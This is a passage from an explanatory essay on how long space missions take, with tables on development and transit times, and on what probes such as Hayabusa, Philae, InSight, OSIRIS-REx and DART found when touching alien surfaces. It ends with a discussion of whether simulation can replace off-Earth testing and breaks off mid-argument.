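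| Tianwen-1 | 54 (70%) | 7 (9%) | 16 (21%) | | 5.1 years |
| Psyche | 81 (46%) | 70 (40%) | 26 (15%) | | 12.6 years |
| DART | 53 (83%) | 10 (16%) | 1 (2%) | | 5.3 years |
| Tianwen-2 | | 14 | 9 | 7 | |

The median time from approval to arrival is 6.2 years for the nine missions with a known approval date. OSIRIS-REx returned samples to Earth 12.3 years after approval, and Hayabusa2 took 9.6 years.

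This hand-picked sample covers a range of destinations, countries and development times, and includes enough asteroid missions to compare them with Mars missions. It leaves out projects that ended before launch and spacecraft lost on the way, so it understates the time agencies spend per successful mission.

The shares also depend on where counting starts and stops. If counting starts in May 2019, when NASA committed to a cost and schedule for Psyche, the mission's development lasts 53 months instead of 81, and transit becomes the longest phase. When OSIRIS-REx reached Bennu, its team spoke of more than a decade of planning and work. Counting from ten years before arrival would raise its development share from 43% to 53%. Perseverance was still operating in October 2026, and including that extra time would lower its development share from 75% to 55%.

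### What fills the years before launch

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2023) describes the stages of NASA projects and gives the dates of the reviews between them. It dates Psyche's selection to December 2016, a month before the public announcement.

| Stage of Psyche's development | Time taken |
|---|---|
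| Requirements, technology and preliminary design | 29 months |
| Final design, up to the critical design review | 12 months |
| Making parts, up to the review before assembly | 7 months |
| Assembly, testing and launch preparation | 34 months, against 20 planned |

Parts can arrive late or faulty. On OSAM-1, a satellite-refuelling mission that NASA later cancelled, a design error led to all the robot-arm motors for one payload being damaged during assembly, and late deliveries used up almost three months of spare time in the schedule. On PACE, an Earth-observing satellite, engineers found that moisture had corroded bearings in the wheels that point the spacecraft, so they bought new ones.

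Because of budget limits, the NEO Surveyor team disbanded its spacecraft group and planned to reassemble it in 2024. The project scheduled 29 months between its preliminary and critical design reviews, compared with 14 for Psyche.

Better design tools could shorten the 41 months Psyche spent on requirements and design, and could write and check much of its software. An automated factory that made its own motors and bearings could replace a bad batch in days. Reviews could go faster if software prepared the evidence, though people would still need time to decide which risks to accept. These changes would help with a funding gap only by making the project cheaper.

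Some tests take a fixed time because they depend on a physical process. In one such test, engineers repeatedly heat and cool a spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, where it loses heat almost entirely by radiation. To cool by 40 degrees, a one-tonne spacecraft with the heat capacity of aluminium must lose 36 megajoules. If it radiates 500 watts more than it absorbs, that takes 20 hours. If warming takes as long as cooling, eight cycles last about 13 days. A factory could test many spacecraft at once, but each would still take about 13 days.

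Life tests take much longer. Proving that a thruster can fire for 20,000 hours takes 2.3 years of continuous firing. For the electric thrusters meant for Gateway, GAO listed delivery of the flight units in July 2024 and the life-test report in October 2028. Engineers can build and even launch hardware before the test ends, but they risk discovering a fault too late. They can sometimes shorten a test by using higher temperatures or loads to speed up wear, but only if they know that this does not change how the part fails.

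Clementine shows how much time a project can save by using existing parts. The US Department of Defense built it mainly to test lightweight cameras and other components. According to the National Academies, the small team went from approval to launch in 22 months, with a fixed launch date, a large pool of newly developed technology and contracts already in place. The team chose instruments that were available rather than the best ones for lunar science. The spacecraft mapped the Moon, but a software error then used up the gas that controlled its orientation and ended plans for an asteroid flyby. This one fault does not show that the schedule was too short, and Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000) recommends Clementine's management, including an experienced manager with full responsibility, as a way to avoid failures like NASA's two lost Mars missions of 1999.

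### How a few months became three and a half years

Psyche was due to launch between 1 August and 11 October 2022. Its flight software and test equipment arrived late, and engineers then found that the software did not work properly with the simulators used to test it. According to JPL's *NASA Announces Launch Delay for Its Psyche Asteroid Mission* (2022), engineers had fixed that problem by the time NASA called off the launch in June, but too little time remained to test the software fully.

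| Launch | Arrival at Psyche |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2026 |
| 2023 | 2029 |
| 2024 | 2030 |

The Psyche spacecraft launched 14 months late. NASA's *10 Things, June 5* (2017) gives a cruise of 3.5 years for the original 2022 launch, which would have ended in early 2026. Psyche should now arrive in August 2029, about 42 months later than first planned, a delay three times as long as the launch delay. A Mars mission that misses its launch window, such as MMX, usually arrives about 26 months late.

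Psyche's delay was longer because the spacecraft needed to fly past Mars to gain speed and tilt its orbit, so Earth, Mars and the asteroid all had to be in suitable positions. The flyby was originally planned for 2023 and took place on 15 May 2026. JPL's *NASA’s Psyche Mission Aces Mars Flyby, Targets Metal-Rich Asteroid* (2026) reports that it added about 1,000 miles per hour (0.45 km/s) to the spacecraft's speed.

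The same effect had helped the team earlier. NASA first planned to launch Psyche in 2023. JPL's *NASA Moves Up Launch of Psyche Mission to a Metal Asteroid* (2017) reports that launching a year earlier would bring arrival forward by four years. The new route did not need an Earth flyby, but the manufacturer had to design larger solar arrays.

The delay also changed the work planned at the asteroid, because Psyche will be at a different point in its orbit and the Sun will light it differently. GAO reported in 2023 that observations would take 38 months instead of 22. NASA's *The Road to October 2023* describes a later plan that reduced this to 26 months by changing the order of the observing orbits.

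NASA also postponed VERITAS, a Venus orbiter, by at least three years, partly to free experienced staff for projects closer to launch. Janus, a pair of small asteroid probes, was due to share Psyche's rocket. It could not reach its original targets with Psyche's new launch date, and NASA put the finished spacecraft into storage.

A short delay in flight can grow in the same way. NEAR was due to enter orbit around Eros in January 1999, according to the National Academies. An engine burn failed in December 1998, and the spacecraft had to fly for almost 14 more months before it could try again.

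### The same missions with faster development

The next table shows how many months each mission would have taken from approval to arrival if it had flown as it did but development had taken only a year, or only a month. Development's share of the whole mission is in brackets.

| Mission | Actual or planned | One-year development | One-month development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clementine | 23 (85%) | 13 (75%) | 2 (20%) |
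| Mars Pathfinder | 45 (81%) | 19 (57%) | 8 (10%) |
| NEAR | 74 (30%) | 60 (17%) | 49 (2%) |
| OSIRIS-REx | 91 (43%) | 39 (13%) | 28 (1%) |
| Hayabusa2 | 85 (37%) | 54 (14%) | 43 (1%) |
| Perseverance | 98 (75%) | 19 (29%) | 8 (3%) |
| Tianwen-1 | 61 (70%) | 19 (34%) | 8 (4%) |
| Psyche | 151 (46%) | 82 (11%) | 71 (1%) |
| DART | 63 (83%) | 22 (52%) | 11 (8%) |
| Tianwen-2 | | 26 (29%) | 15 (3%) |

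For the nine missions with a known approval date, the median time between approval and arrival falls from 74 months to 22, then to 11, as development is shortened. Returning samples would still take longer, because even with one month of development, OSIRIS-REx would have taken 85 months from approval until its capsule landed, and Hayabusa2 would have taken 73 months.

These figures include no wait for a launch window once the spacecraft is ready. Agencies can plan a mission around a window, but a fault on Mars may appear at any time. A replacement that is ready on a random date waits 13 months on average for the next window. A replacement that takes a year to build misses the first window after the fault about 47% of the time, while one that takes a month misses it about 4% of the time.

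Perseverance shows how launch windows limit the time saved by faster development. NASA announced the mission in December 2012 and launched it in July 2020. If development had taken one year, the rover could just have caught the window of late 2013. Cutting development to one month would have made it ready in January 2013, but it would still have had to wait for the same window.

A rover built by January 2013 and launched that year would also probably have had Curiosity's wheel design. Engineers noticed unexpected damage to those wheels only in autumn 2013, and they later gave Perseverance sturdier ones.

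The next table estimates how short development must be before travel and waiting take up most of the time to a result. The Mars rows include the average 13-month wait for a launch window. The asteroid rows assume that a programme can choose a target with an open window, and use the flight times of OSIRIS-REx and Hayabusa2. The Mars sample figures are for Hohmann transfers.

| Result needed | Travel and waiting | Includes |
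|---|---|---|
| Data from Mars | 20 months | 13 waiting for launch, 7 in transit |
| Data from an asteroid | 27 to 42 months | Transit |
| Samples from Mars | 45 months | 13 waiting for launch, 17 in transit, 15 waiting at Mars |
| Samples from an asteroid | 55 months | Transit both ways |

Past Mars missions took much longer than 20 months to develop, so faster engineering could still save years. For asteroid samples, transit can already take longer than development, as it did for Hayabusa2. DART and Tianwen-2 show that an asteroid trip can be much shorter than the table's range if the target is easy to reach. Lunar landers hardly have to wait for launch windows, so development takes up most of the schedule even if it lasts only a few months.

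### From science missions to cargo

The flight times of these missions apply fairly directly to industrial cargo, but their development times do not. A science spacecraft is usually one of a kind and has to work the first time, often with instruments nobody has built before. A company that sends the same excavator to Mars in every launch window only has to design it once, so building the twentieth could take weeks, though its flight would still take at least as long as a rover's.

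A company with steady funding could also avoid some government delays. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) found a cumulative delay of 14 years across 18 projects in development, or about nine months per project. But the motors that private suppliers made for OSAM-1 had faults, and Psyche still needed new software, although it was a proven type of spacecraft whose main structure and propulsion came from a commercial satellite manufacturer.

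Industrial machines could take longer to test than science spacecraft because their work can wear them out faster. An excavator grinds against rock all day, which wears it far more than taking pictures wears a camera. Its makers would have to run it for years on Earth or accept that its first long test will happen on Mars. After arrival, they would also have to connect the machines and get the whole plant running. None of the ten missions did this, so their working times give little idea of how long it would take.

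## What spacecraft found when they touched asteroids, comets and Mars

Engineers designing an excavator need to know how hard the ground is and how it moves when pushed. For asteroids, comets and most of Mars, they have to estimate both from a distance. Only a few spacecraft have touched such ground, and in several cases it was very different from what their teams had expected.

### Itokawa and comet 67P

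Japan's Hayabusa probe reached Itokawa, an asteroid about 500 metres long, in September 2005. Rough, boulder-strewn ground covered about 80% of the asteroid, although many scientists had expected craters and a layer of fine dust, as on the much larger asteroid Eros. Itokawa's low density showed that about 40% of it was empty space, so it was a pile of rubble rather than a solid rock.

Hayabusa was supposed to fire a small pellet into the asteroid Itokawa and catch the fragments. On the first attempt, a sensor registered an obstacle and the software cancelled the sampling, but the probe kept sinking. It bounced and lay on the surface for about half an hour. Six days later it touched down again for about a second, probably without firing the pellet. A propellant leak followed, and the team lost contact for seven weeks. Hayabusa missed its departure date and reached Earth in 2010 instead of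 2007, a delay close to Itokawa's synodic period of 2.9 years. For Hayabusa2, engineers added a spare reaction wheel, which turns the spacecraft, and folded back the tip of the sampling horn so the horn could lift gravel even if the pellet failed.

ESA's Philae lander had a mass of 100 kg, but on comet 67P it weighed less than a sheet of paper does on Earth. Engineers knew it might bounce, so they gave it a thruster to press it down, two harpoons, and screws in its feet. The team learned before release that the thruster did not work, but went ahead with the landing. On 12 November 2014, Philae touched down at 1 m/s. The harpoons did not fire, and the lander rebounded at about 0.4 m/s. It came to rest two hours later in the shade, about a kilometre away, and ran on its battery for about 60 hours.

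Philae's bounces let it test the comet in several places. The table gives the compressive strength (the pressure at which the material gives way) at each. For comparison, a person standing on one foot exerts about 20,000 pascals.

| Contact | Evidence | Compressive strength |
|---|---|---|
| First touchdown | Marks left by the feet | About 1,000 Pa |
| A boulder it struck later | A dent 25 cm deep in the ice | Less than 12 Pa |
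| Final resting place | A hammered probe that would not go in | At least 2,000,000 Pa |

On a comet about 4 km across, the hardest place is more than 100,000 times as hard as the softest. A drill designed for one could be useless at the other. No lander has visited a comet since those measurements, so nobody has tested a better design.

### A heat probe on Mars

NASA's InSight lander carried a German heat probe, nicknamed the mole, that was meant to hammer itself 3 to 5 metres into Mars. The mole was a 40 cm rod with a spring-driven hammer inside. Each blow drove it down and then kicked it back, so it needed friction from the surrounding sand to hold it in place. Its designers expected loose sand that would flow in and grip the rod.

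The mole began hammering on 28 February 2019 and soon stalled. Under a thin layer of dust, it had hit a crust of weakly cemented soil, perhaps 20 cm thick. Its blows crushed the crust and left an open pit around it. With little friction to hold it, the mole bounced in place.

The team had no spare probe, so it used the lander's robot arm, which nobody had designed for this job. The scoop first pinned the mole against the side of the pit, and the mole advanced a few centimetres before backing halfway out of the ground. The team then pushed on its top. By January 2021 the mole was just below the surface, but 500 more hammer blows moved it no deeper, and NASA gave up. The mole did measure how well the top 40 cm of soil conducts heat. The team concluded that a heavier mole could have had a stronger hammer and less recoil, but no mission has flown one.

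### Ryugu and Bennu

Before Hayabusa2 reached Ryugu in 2018, telescope measurements of the asteroid's heat suggested a surface of grains 1 to 10 millimetres across. The team had planned to find a flat landing area about 100 metres wide. But boulders covered the whole asteroid, so the team had to settle for a 6-metre gap, which the spacecraft reached by steering towards a marker it had dropped.

In April 2019, Hayabusa2 shot a 2 kg copper projectile into Ryugu at 2 km/s. It dug a crater about 14.5 metres across, roughly the size expected in loose sand under Ryugu's weak gravity. Boulders covered the surface, but almost nothing held them together.

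Bennu also surprised the OSIRIS-REx team when the probe arrived in December 2018. Heat measurements had suggested grains of a few centimetres or less, and radar from Earth had shown only one large boulder. The probe found more than 200 boulders over 10 metres across. The team responded with the picture-matching guidance that let the probe hit a much smaller site.

When OSIRIS-REx touched that site in October 2020, its sampling head met very little resistance. It entered at 10 cm/s and sank about 49 cm before the probe's thrusters lifted it away. The contact, the thrusters and a burst of nitrogen released to stir up the sample left an elliptical crater about 9 metres long.

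The mission's scientists inferred the strength of the ground from the forces on the probe. Those forces best fitted loose material with almost no cohesion (stickiness between grains) and a density of 500 to 700 kg per cubic metre, about half Bennu's average. A separate study of the debris around one of Bennu's older craters put the surface strength at no more than about 2 pascals. The new crater's size alone is weaker evidence of the ground's strength, because the thrusters dug part of the crater.

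The sampling head picked up so much material that stones held its flap open and grains escaped. The team cancelled a manoeuvre meant to weigh the sample and sealed it in the capsule early. They also added a last flyby in April 2021 to photograph the crater.

### Dimorphos

Dimorphos, the 151-metre asteroid that DART hit in September 2022, orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. Each orbit originally took 11 hours and 55 minutes, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

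The 33 minutes correspond to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimetres per second. DART had a mass of about 580 kg and was moving at 6.1 km/s, so its own momentum accounts for only about 0.8 millimetres per second, given Dimorphos's estimated mass of 4.3 million tonnes. Most of the push came from recoil as rubble flew off the asteroid, back the way DART had come. The DART team calculated that Dimorphos gained 3.6 times the spacecraft's momentum, with a range of 2.2 to 4.9 times depending on the asteroid's density.

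Simulations before DART's impact had given multipliers from one to about five, depending on the asteroid's strength and porosity, which scientists did not know. The result fell within that range. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) describes the 33 minutes as far more than experts had predicted, but that is true only of estimates that assumed little recoil.

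ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in late 2026. Scientists had debated whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or had little visible effect. In November, ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* announced the first close-up results. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), the side DART struck is now flat, with a crater across the asteroid's width, but the boulder fields elsewhere on Dimorphos look the same as in DART's pictures. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres across are orbiting the pair.

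That last finding is a first test of a model in *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026). The model predicts that falling debris covered most boulders on Dimorphos and left some of the larger ones partly exposed. It is a first-order estimate that leaves out the asteroid's rotation and irregular shape, and the gravity of Didymos. Hera's first pictures have a resolution of about 3 metres per pixel, while DART's last ones showed boulders as small as 30 cm, so a thin layer of debris could have buried many small boulders without Hera detecting it.

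Hera's team now has to allow for the orbiting boulders as the spacecraft moves closer. The team planned to bring Hera to about 13 km in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027. One of them, Juventas, will probe the interior of Dimorphos with radar and later try to land. Hera will also measure the asteroid's mass, which should narrow the range for DART's multiplier.

### Kamoʻoalewa and Phobos

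China's Tianwen-2 came within 20 km of the asteroid Kamoʻoalewa in July 2026. Sky at Night Magazine's *This is the first ever close-up image of Earth’s ‘mini moon’* reports that the asteroid is only about 20 metres across, while ground-based estimates had put it at 40 to 100. Telescopes had measured how much sunlight it reflects, and a small bright asteroid can reflect as much as a large dark one. A 20-metre asteroid has a quarter of the area of a 40-metre one, so its surface must be four times as reflective to reflect the same amount of light.

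The surface of Kamo'oalewa is still uncertain. *Shape, regolith size and thickness, SMFe^0 content, and spectral type* (2026) collects the predictions made before arrival. One estimate from heat measurements implies grains between millimetres and decimetres in size. Another implies grains under 3 millimetres, based on the Yarkovsky effect, a slight push from the heat an asteroid radiates that slowly changes its orbit. The strength of that push also depends on the asteroid's size, and the size estimates were too large by at least a factor of two, so the second estimate will need recalculating. *Tianwen-2 target asteroid (469219) Kamo'oalewa probably develops an Itokawa-compositional but ultra-highly space-weathered* (2026) also predicts fine grains and concludes that Tianwen-2 could sample them.

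Tianwen-2's designers prepared the probe for different kinds of surface. It can hover and reach down for loose material, touch the surface briefly, or clamp itself to the rock with four arms tipped with drills, according to Astronomy's *Tianwen-2 arrives at target asteroid Kamoʻoalewa* (2026). In *科学与健康｜追问太阳系早期奥秘 天问二号开启科学探测*, 顾 and 胡 (2026) report for China's Xinhua news agency that the team will choose a method after studying the surface, because nobody knows whether it is hard rock or soft dust. No spacecraft had clamped itself to an asteroid when China first described the plan. In an interview in Stahl's *China’s Tianwen-2 mission has (probably) arrived at a quasi-moon of Earth* (2026), the journalist Andrew Jones says he expects the probe to try clamping only if the surface allows.

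No spacecraft has tested how much weight the surface of Mars's moon Phobos will bear. The surface temperature changes quickly between day and night, which suggests fine dust. The Japanese mission MMX will release a 25 kg rover, Idefix, in early 2029 and land its main spacecraft in 2030, according to ESA. On Phobos, the rover will weigh as much as 15 grams does on Earth. Before the main landing, the team should be able to measure how firm the ground is from how far the rover's wheels sink. The team could then change the landing site or the commands, but not the spacecraft's legs or its two sampling devices.

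### Why measurements from a distance misled

The heat measurements of Ryugu and Bennu were accurate. Before OSIRIS-REx arrived, astronomers had estimated Bennu's thermal inertia, its resistance to changes in temperature, at about 310 in standard units, and the probe measured 350. The error came from converting that number into a grain size. Thermal inertia is

√(heat conductivity × density × heat capacity)

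In a vacuum, heat passes between loose grains only through their small points of contact and as radiation across the gaps. Fine dust conducts heat very badly, gravel somewhat better and solid rock far better. Scientists used these differences to estimate grain size, but porous rock also conducts badly. The table uses plausible round values.

| Material | Conductivity (W/m·K) | Density (kg/m³) | Heat capacity (J/kg·K) | Thermal inertia |
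|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense rock | 2 | 2,900 | 800 | 2,150 |
| Very porous boulder | 0.1 | 1,400 | 600 | 290 |
| Gravel about 1 cm across | 0.08 | 1,500 | 600 | 270 |
| Fine dust | 0.003 | 1,200 | 600 | 46 |

Boulders and gravel can look almost the same in thermal measurements made from a distance. MASCOT, a small lander that Hayabusa2 dropped on Ryugu, confirmed this in October 2018 when it measured a single boulder and found a thermal inertia of about 280. Phobos's thermal inertia is much lower, which makes dust more likely, though Hayabusa2 also found a few boulders on Ryugu that were more than 70% empty space.

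Heat measurements also cover only a shallow layer. On Bennu, which rotates every 4.3 hours, the daily warming and cooling fade within about 2.4 cm of the surface if the ground resembles the porous boulder in the table. The sampling head reached about twenty times that depth.

Strength is even harder to measure remotely, because a small amount of cement between grains can turn sand into a crust without much changing its temperature or appearance. At InSight's landing site, the heat data indicated sand, and the ground was mostly sand-sized grains, but they were stuck together.

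Very weak gravity adds another difficulty, because people have no everyday experience of how loose ground behaves in it. On Earth, material as light as Bennu's subsurface would be under about 3,000 pascals of pressure from its own weight at a depth of half a metre. On Bennu, the pressure at that depth is about 0.02 pascals, which is too little to pack the grains together, so a probe can easily push them aside.

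On a fast-spinning asteroid, the same weak gravity makes even slight stickiness between grains important. Kamoʻoalewa turns once every 28 minutes. If it has the density of ordinary rock, the outward acceleration at its equator is about twenty times as strong as its gravity, so loose grains there would fly off without cohesion. A cohesion of a few thousandths of a pascal, far too weak to notice in a handful of powder on Earth, would hold down a centimetre of dust. Digging would break this weak bond, and much of the material would drift away.

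Digging is difficult on Bennu too. A one-tonne excavator would weigh about 0.08 newtons there, the weight of 8 grams on Earth. If it pushed down with 10 newtons and the ground held, the reaction would accelerate it to escape speed in about 20 seconds. It would need an anchor, but OSIRIS-REx's measurements suggest that the top half metre of ground would barely hold one.

### What the record shows about surprises

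These missions are well known partly because they went wrong or produced striking results, so judging by them alone would overstate how often the ground causes a machine to fail. NEAR was not designed to land, but it landed on Eros in 2001 and kept sending data for two weeks. Spirit, Opportunity, Phoenix, Curiosity, Perseverance and the InSight lander all landed safely on Mars. Reports on such landings contain much less about the ground because it caused no trouble.

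Among the missions in this record, an unexpected surface did not usually mean failure.

| Mission | Goal for the contact | Result | Room to adjust on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayabusa | A sample of surface rock | About 1,500 grains, mostly under 0.01 mm | A second attempt |
| Philae | A fixed landing and a drilled sample | About 60 hours of data, no confirmed sample | Little after release |
| InSight's mole | 3 to 5 m deep | About 40 cm | A robot arm, but no spare mole |
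| Hayabusa2 | 0.1 g of sample | 5.4 g | Months to search, several markers, two touchdowns |
| OSIRIS-REx | 60 g of sample | 121.6 g | Almost two years to search, nitrogen for three attempts |
| DART | An orbit at least 73 seconds shorter | 33 minutes shorter | None |

Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx far exceeded their goals even though both teams had misjudged the surface. The teams had time to study it, guidance they could improve with software, and enough supplies for another attempt. Philae and the mole, by contrast, depended on a single device gripping the ground. Perseverance also benefited from being able to try again. Its first rock core crumbled in August 2021 and left the sample tube empty, so the team chose a firmer rock and succeeded a month later.

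An industrial machine would probably meet more surprises, because most of these contacts were brief and gentle. OSIRIS-REx pressed on Bennu for a few seconds. The mole came closest to industrial work, with thousands of hammer blows over nearly two years, but it got no deeper than its own length.

Some of the trouble came from faults in the spacecraft rather than from the surfaces they touched. More testing on Earth might have revealed the faults behind Hayabusa's cancelled sampling and Philae's failed thruster and harpoons.

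Designers could also have anticipated some of the surfaces from existing data. The Viking landers found crusty, clumping soil on Mars in 1976, so the mole's designers had reason to prepare for a crust, although they could not have known how thick it was at InSight's site. Pictures taken under InSight soon after it landed also showed pits with steep walls, a sign of cohesive soil, but by then it was too late to redesign the mole.

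Some carbon-rich meteorites contain many small holes and conduct heat poorly, which was some evidence that asteroid boulders might be porous. But the most porous rocks probably break up in Earth's atmosphere, so meteorite collections contain mainly the stronger ones. Researchers using only meteorites would therefore have underestimated how porous Ryugu's boulders were.

A better telescope measurement came close to Kamoʻoalewa's actual size. *Astronomy* reports that a paper posted on 1 July 2026, five days before China announced Tianwen-2's arrival, estimated a diameter of 18 metres from James Webb Space Telescope observations. The spacecraft had left Earth more than a year before the paper was posted.

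OSIRIS-REx was also already in flight when Hayabusa2 showed in June 2018 that a surface with low thermal inertia could consist of boulders. Ten months later, Ryugu's artificial crater showed how weak such ground could be. OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu a year and a half after that, so its team had time to expect soft ground and adjust the commands, but not to send a different sampling arm. Philae's designers had no measurements from a comet's surface showing that its strength could vary so widely, because Philae left Earth in March 2004 and the first machine to strike a comet, NASA's Deep Impact probe, did not reach Tempel 1 until July 2005.

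## Can better simulation and design replace tests off Earth?

If a simulation had predicted the crust under InSight's mole, engineers could have redesigned the mole before launch instead of learning about the crust when the mole failed. Better simulation could likewise speed up the growth of space industry by letting engineers on Earth find design flaws that would otherwise each take a trip to discover.

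### Machines that worked the first time

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, had to fly in air about 1% as dense as Earth's. Engineers at JPL tested it in a vacuum chamber filled with thin carbon dioxide, while a line pulled it upwards to offset Earth's stronger gravity. It flew on its first attempt in April 2021 and made 72 flights, although the team had planned at most five. On the last one, in January 2024, it flew over smooth sand ripples with too few visible features for its navigation system to track, landed hard and broke its blades. Tests on Earth had been enough to get the aerodynamics right but had not prevented this navigation failure.

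The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded correctly in January 2022, although the failure of any one of 344 items could have ended the mission. Engineers had practised the unfolding on the ground for years. In a 2018 test, loud noise shook screws and washers loose from the sunshield cover, and engineers fixed the problem before launch.

The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight to orbit in 1981. During re-entry, a flap under the tail had to tilt about twice as far as predicted to hold the nose at the right angle, because wind tunnels had not reproduced the behaviour of extremely hot air. The flap had enough range, and the crew landed safely.

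Engineers could build these machines without testing them in space because they knew the conditions well. Other missions had measured the Martian air, and a vacuum is much the same everywhere. When a prediction was wrong, as with the Shuttle's flap, the design had enough spare capacity to make up for the error.

### Nuclear weapons without explosions

The most ambitious use of simulation in place of tests is probably the upkeep of nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing them underground in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have run supercomputer simulations, taken warheads apart and done experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether ageing warheads would still work.

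These simulations depend on data from 1,054 earlier tests. Scientists can check a new program by seeing whether it reproduces the measured result of an old test. The laboratories also continue to take measurements. To learn how plutonium ages, they added a more radioactive isotope to speed up the damage, and in 2006 they concluded that the cores of most weapons should last at least 85 years. The government says it will base the nuclear parts of a planned new warhead, the W93, on designs it has already tested.

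Weapons work therefore shows that simulation can replace further tests of a machine when people have already tested similar machines many times. A company that wants to dig on an asteroid has no such test record, only data from a few brief contacts by science probes.

### Surrogate models and automated laboratories

A surrogate model is a neural network trained to reproduce the results of a slower simulation or a set of past measurements. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Each forecast still begins with that day's measured weather.

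A surrogate model of digging could let an engineer compare thousands of bucket shapes in the time a detailed simulation takes to test a few. Its results would be reliable only for ground similar to that in its training data.

Automated laboratories speed up measurements. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool did 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. In 2023, the A-Lab team in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists who examined the data argued that none of the materials was new. These laboratories could greatly shorten the design stage of the iteration cycle. They could also run wear tests on many parts at once, but the tests would have to use samples or imitations of another world's ground.

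### A simulation that needed one number from Bennu

*The Design Reference Asteroid for the OSIRIS-REx Mission Target (101955) Bennu* (2014) warned that the OSIRIS-REx team had very little data on how loose stones react when they weigh almost nothing. Low-gravity flights had given encouraging but ambiguous results, partly because the motion at the start of each experiment disturbed the stones. The team planned to simulate the ground grain by grain. *OSIRIS-REx* (2017) describes simulations with adjustable particle sizes and cohesion, whose results the team would compare with the forces on the probe after contact.

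Walsh, Ballouz and colleagues (2022), in *Near-zero cohesion and loose packing of Bennu’s near subsurface*, report what those forces showed. Their model treats the ground as thousands of rough spheres and follows each one as the sampling head pushes in. For weakly cohesive ground, it gives two very different outcomes, depending on how much of the volume the grains fill:

| Share of the volume filled by grains | Force on the sampling head | Depth |
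|---|---|---|
| Half or less | Below about 60 newtons | The head keeps sinking |
| 60% or more | Above about 60 newtons, unless the grains slide very easily | Only a few centimetres if friction is high |

The measured force never exceeded 10 to 15 newtons before the probe released its gas, so the ground was loosely packed. To calculate its density, the team used a formula fitted to the simulations for this particular head:

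force = 0.62 × tan(friction angle) × density × speed^(4/3)

With a speed of 0.1 m/s and a friction angle of 40 degrees, the measured force implies a density of 440 to 600 kg per cubic metre. The team had to assume the friction angle, and based it on the steepest slopes near the site. If the true angle were 30 degrees, the implied density would be about 45% higher. *Physical Analysis of Bennu Samples Reveals Regolith Production by Collisional Disruption* (2026) later used videos of the returned grains to estimate how steeply they pile up, which is a way to measure that angle.

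The simulation was useful before contact because it showed how each kind of ground would affect the probe, but it could not show which kind Bennu had. *Rubble Pile Asteroids* (2018) called the planned touchdown a controlled experiment in its own right because the probe's mass and speed were known.

Analysts have also learned a lot about Bennu without touching it. *Inferring interiors and structural history of top-shaped asteroids* combined Bennu's visible features with simulations of how it could have formed. A surface cohesion above about 0.78 pascals would have prevented the boulder movements seen in the pictures. That limit is tighter than the one from contact, where strength estimates by Walsh and colleagues only narrowed cohesion to between about 0.2 and 20 pascals. But the pictures and simulations did not reveal the loose packing that made the probe sink.

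### Orion's heat shield

The heat shield on Orion, the capsule that carries NASA's Artemis crews, uses Avcoat, which carries off heat as it chars and wears away in a controlled manner. Engineers tested the shield's materials more than 1,000 times in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas over a sample. Before Orion returned from its first trip around the Moon in December 2022, a manager of the heat-shield team said in NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion’s Heat Shield Ready* that everything indicated the system would work well.

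The capsule landed safely, but pieces of charred material had broken off in more than 100 places. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then entered again. NASA explains that between the dips, the shield heated more gently than in the ground tests. Char formed more slowly, but the hot material kept producing gas. The gas could not escape, and its pressure cracked the shield's Avcoat. The harsher ground tests had produced porous char that let the gas out.

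Engineers needed the flight to discover this. They cut about 200 samples from the recovered shield, used its sensor data to recreate the flight conditions in an improved arc jet, and ran 121 tests. A few naturally porous areas of Avcoat had not cracked. Engineers had known about those areas before the flight but had not seen why they mattered. The Space Review quotes an official who blamed a chain of small causes, including changes to the Avcoat recipe and knowledge lost since the Apollo programme.

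Orion partly supports the case for better reasoning, because a better analyst might have asked for a gentler test before the flight. But that analyst would still have had to run the test, in an arc jet capable of it. The flight also exposed faults unrelated to the char, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). Bolts between the capsule and its service module melted unexpectedly, and radiation disturbed the power system 24 times.

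For Artemis II in April 2026, NASA kept the same shield design and shortened the flight path through the atmosphere. The shield lost char in nine places instead of 103, and NASA found its performance in line with predictions from the model, which now included the missing conditions. A heat shield that cracked on the way to the Martian surface would be much harder to learn from, since nobody there could cut it up and X-ray the pieces.

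### Why Starship's flights are weaker evidence

SpaceX relies openly on flight tests. Before Starship's first flight in April 2023, an engine test at about half power suggested that the concrete under the rocket would survive one launch. During the launch, the engines ran at higher power and dug a crater in it. On a flight in January 2025, the upper stage shook several times harder than it had in ground tests, which probably caused the leaks and fire that destroyed it.

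Starship made its first 15 flights in about 43 months, or one every 93 days on average. A machine that needed 15 attempts, one per Mars window, would take 30 years.

However, SpaceX also flies early because it can build rockets quickly, and more analysis might have caught some of these faults. NASA's Space Launch System reached orbit on its first flight in 2022 after years of ground tests, although its main engines came from the Shuttle. Starship's flight tests found faults, but we can't tell from them how many simulation could have found.

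### What reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning can get more out of existing data, but it cannot supply a measurement missing from them. Suppose a company wants to dig on Mars, and every picture, heat reading and radar echo fits equally well with loose sand that gives way at a pressure of 20,000 pascals and cemented soil that holds until 1,000,000 pascals.

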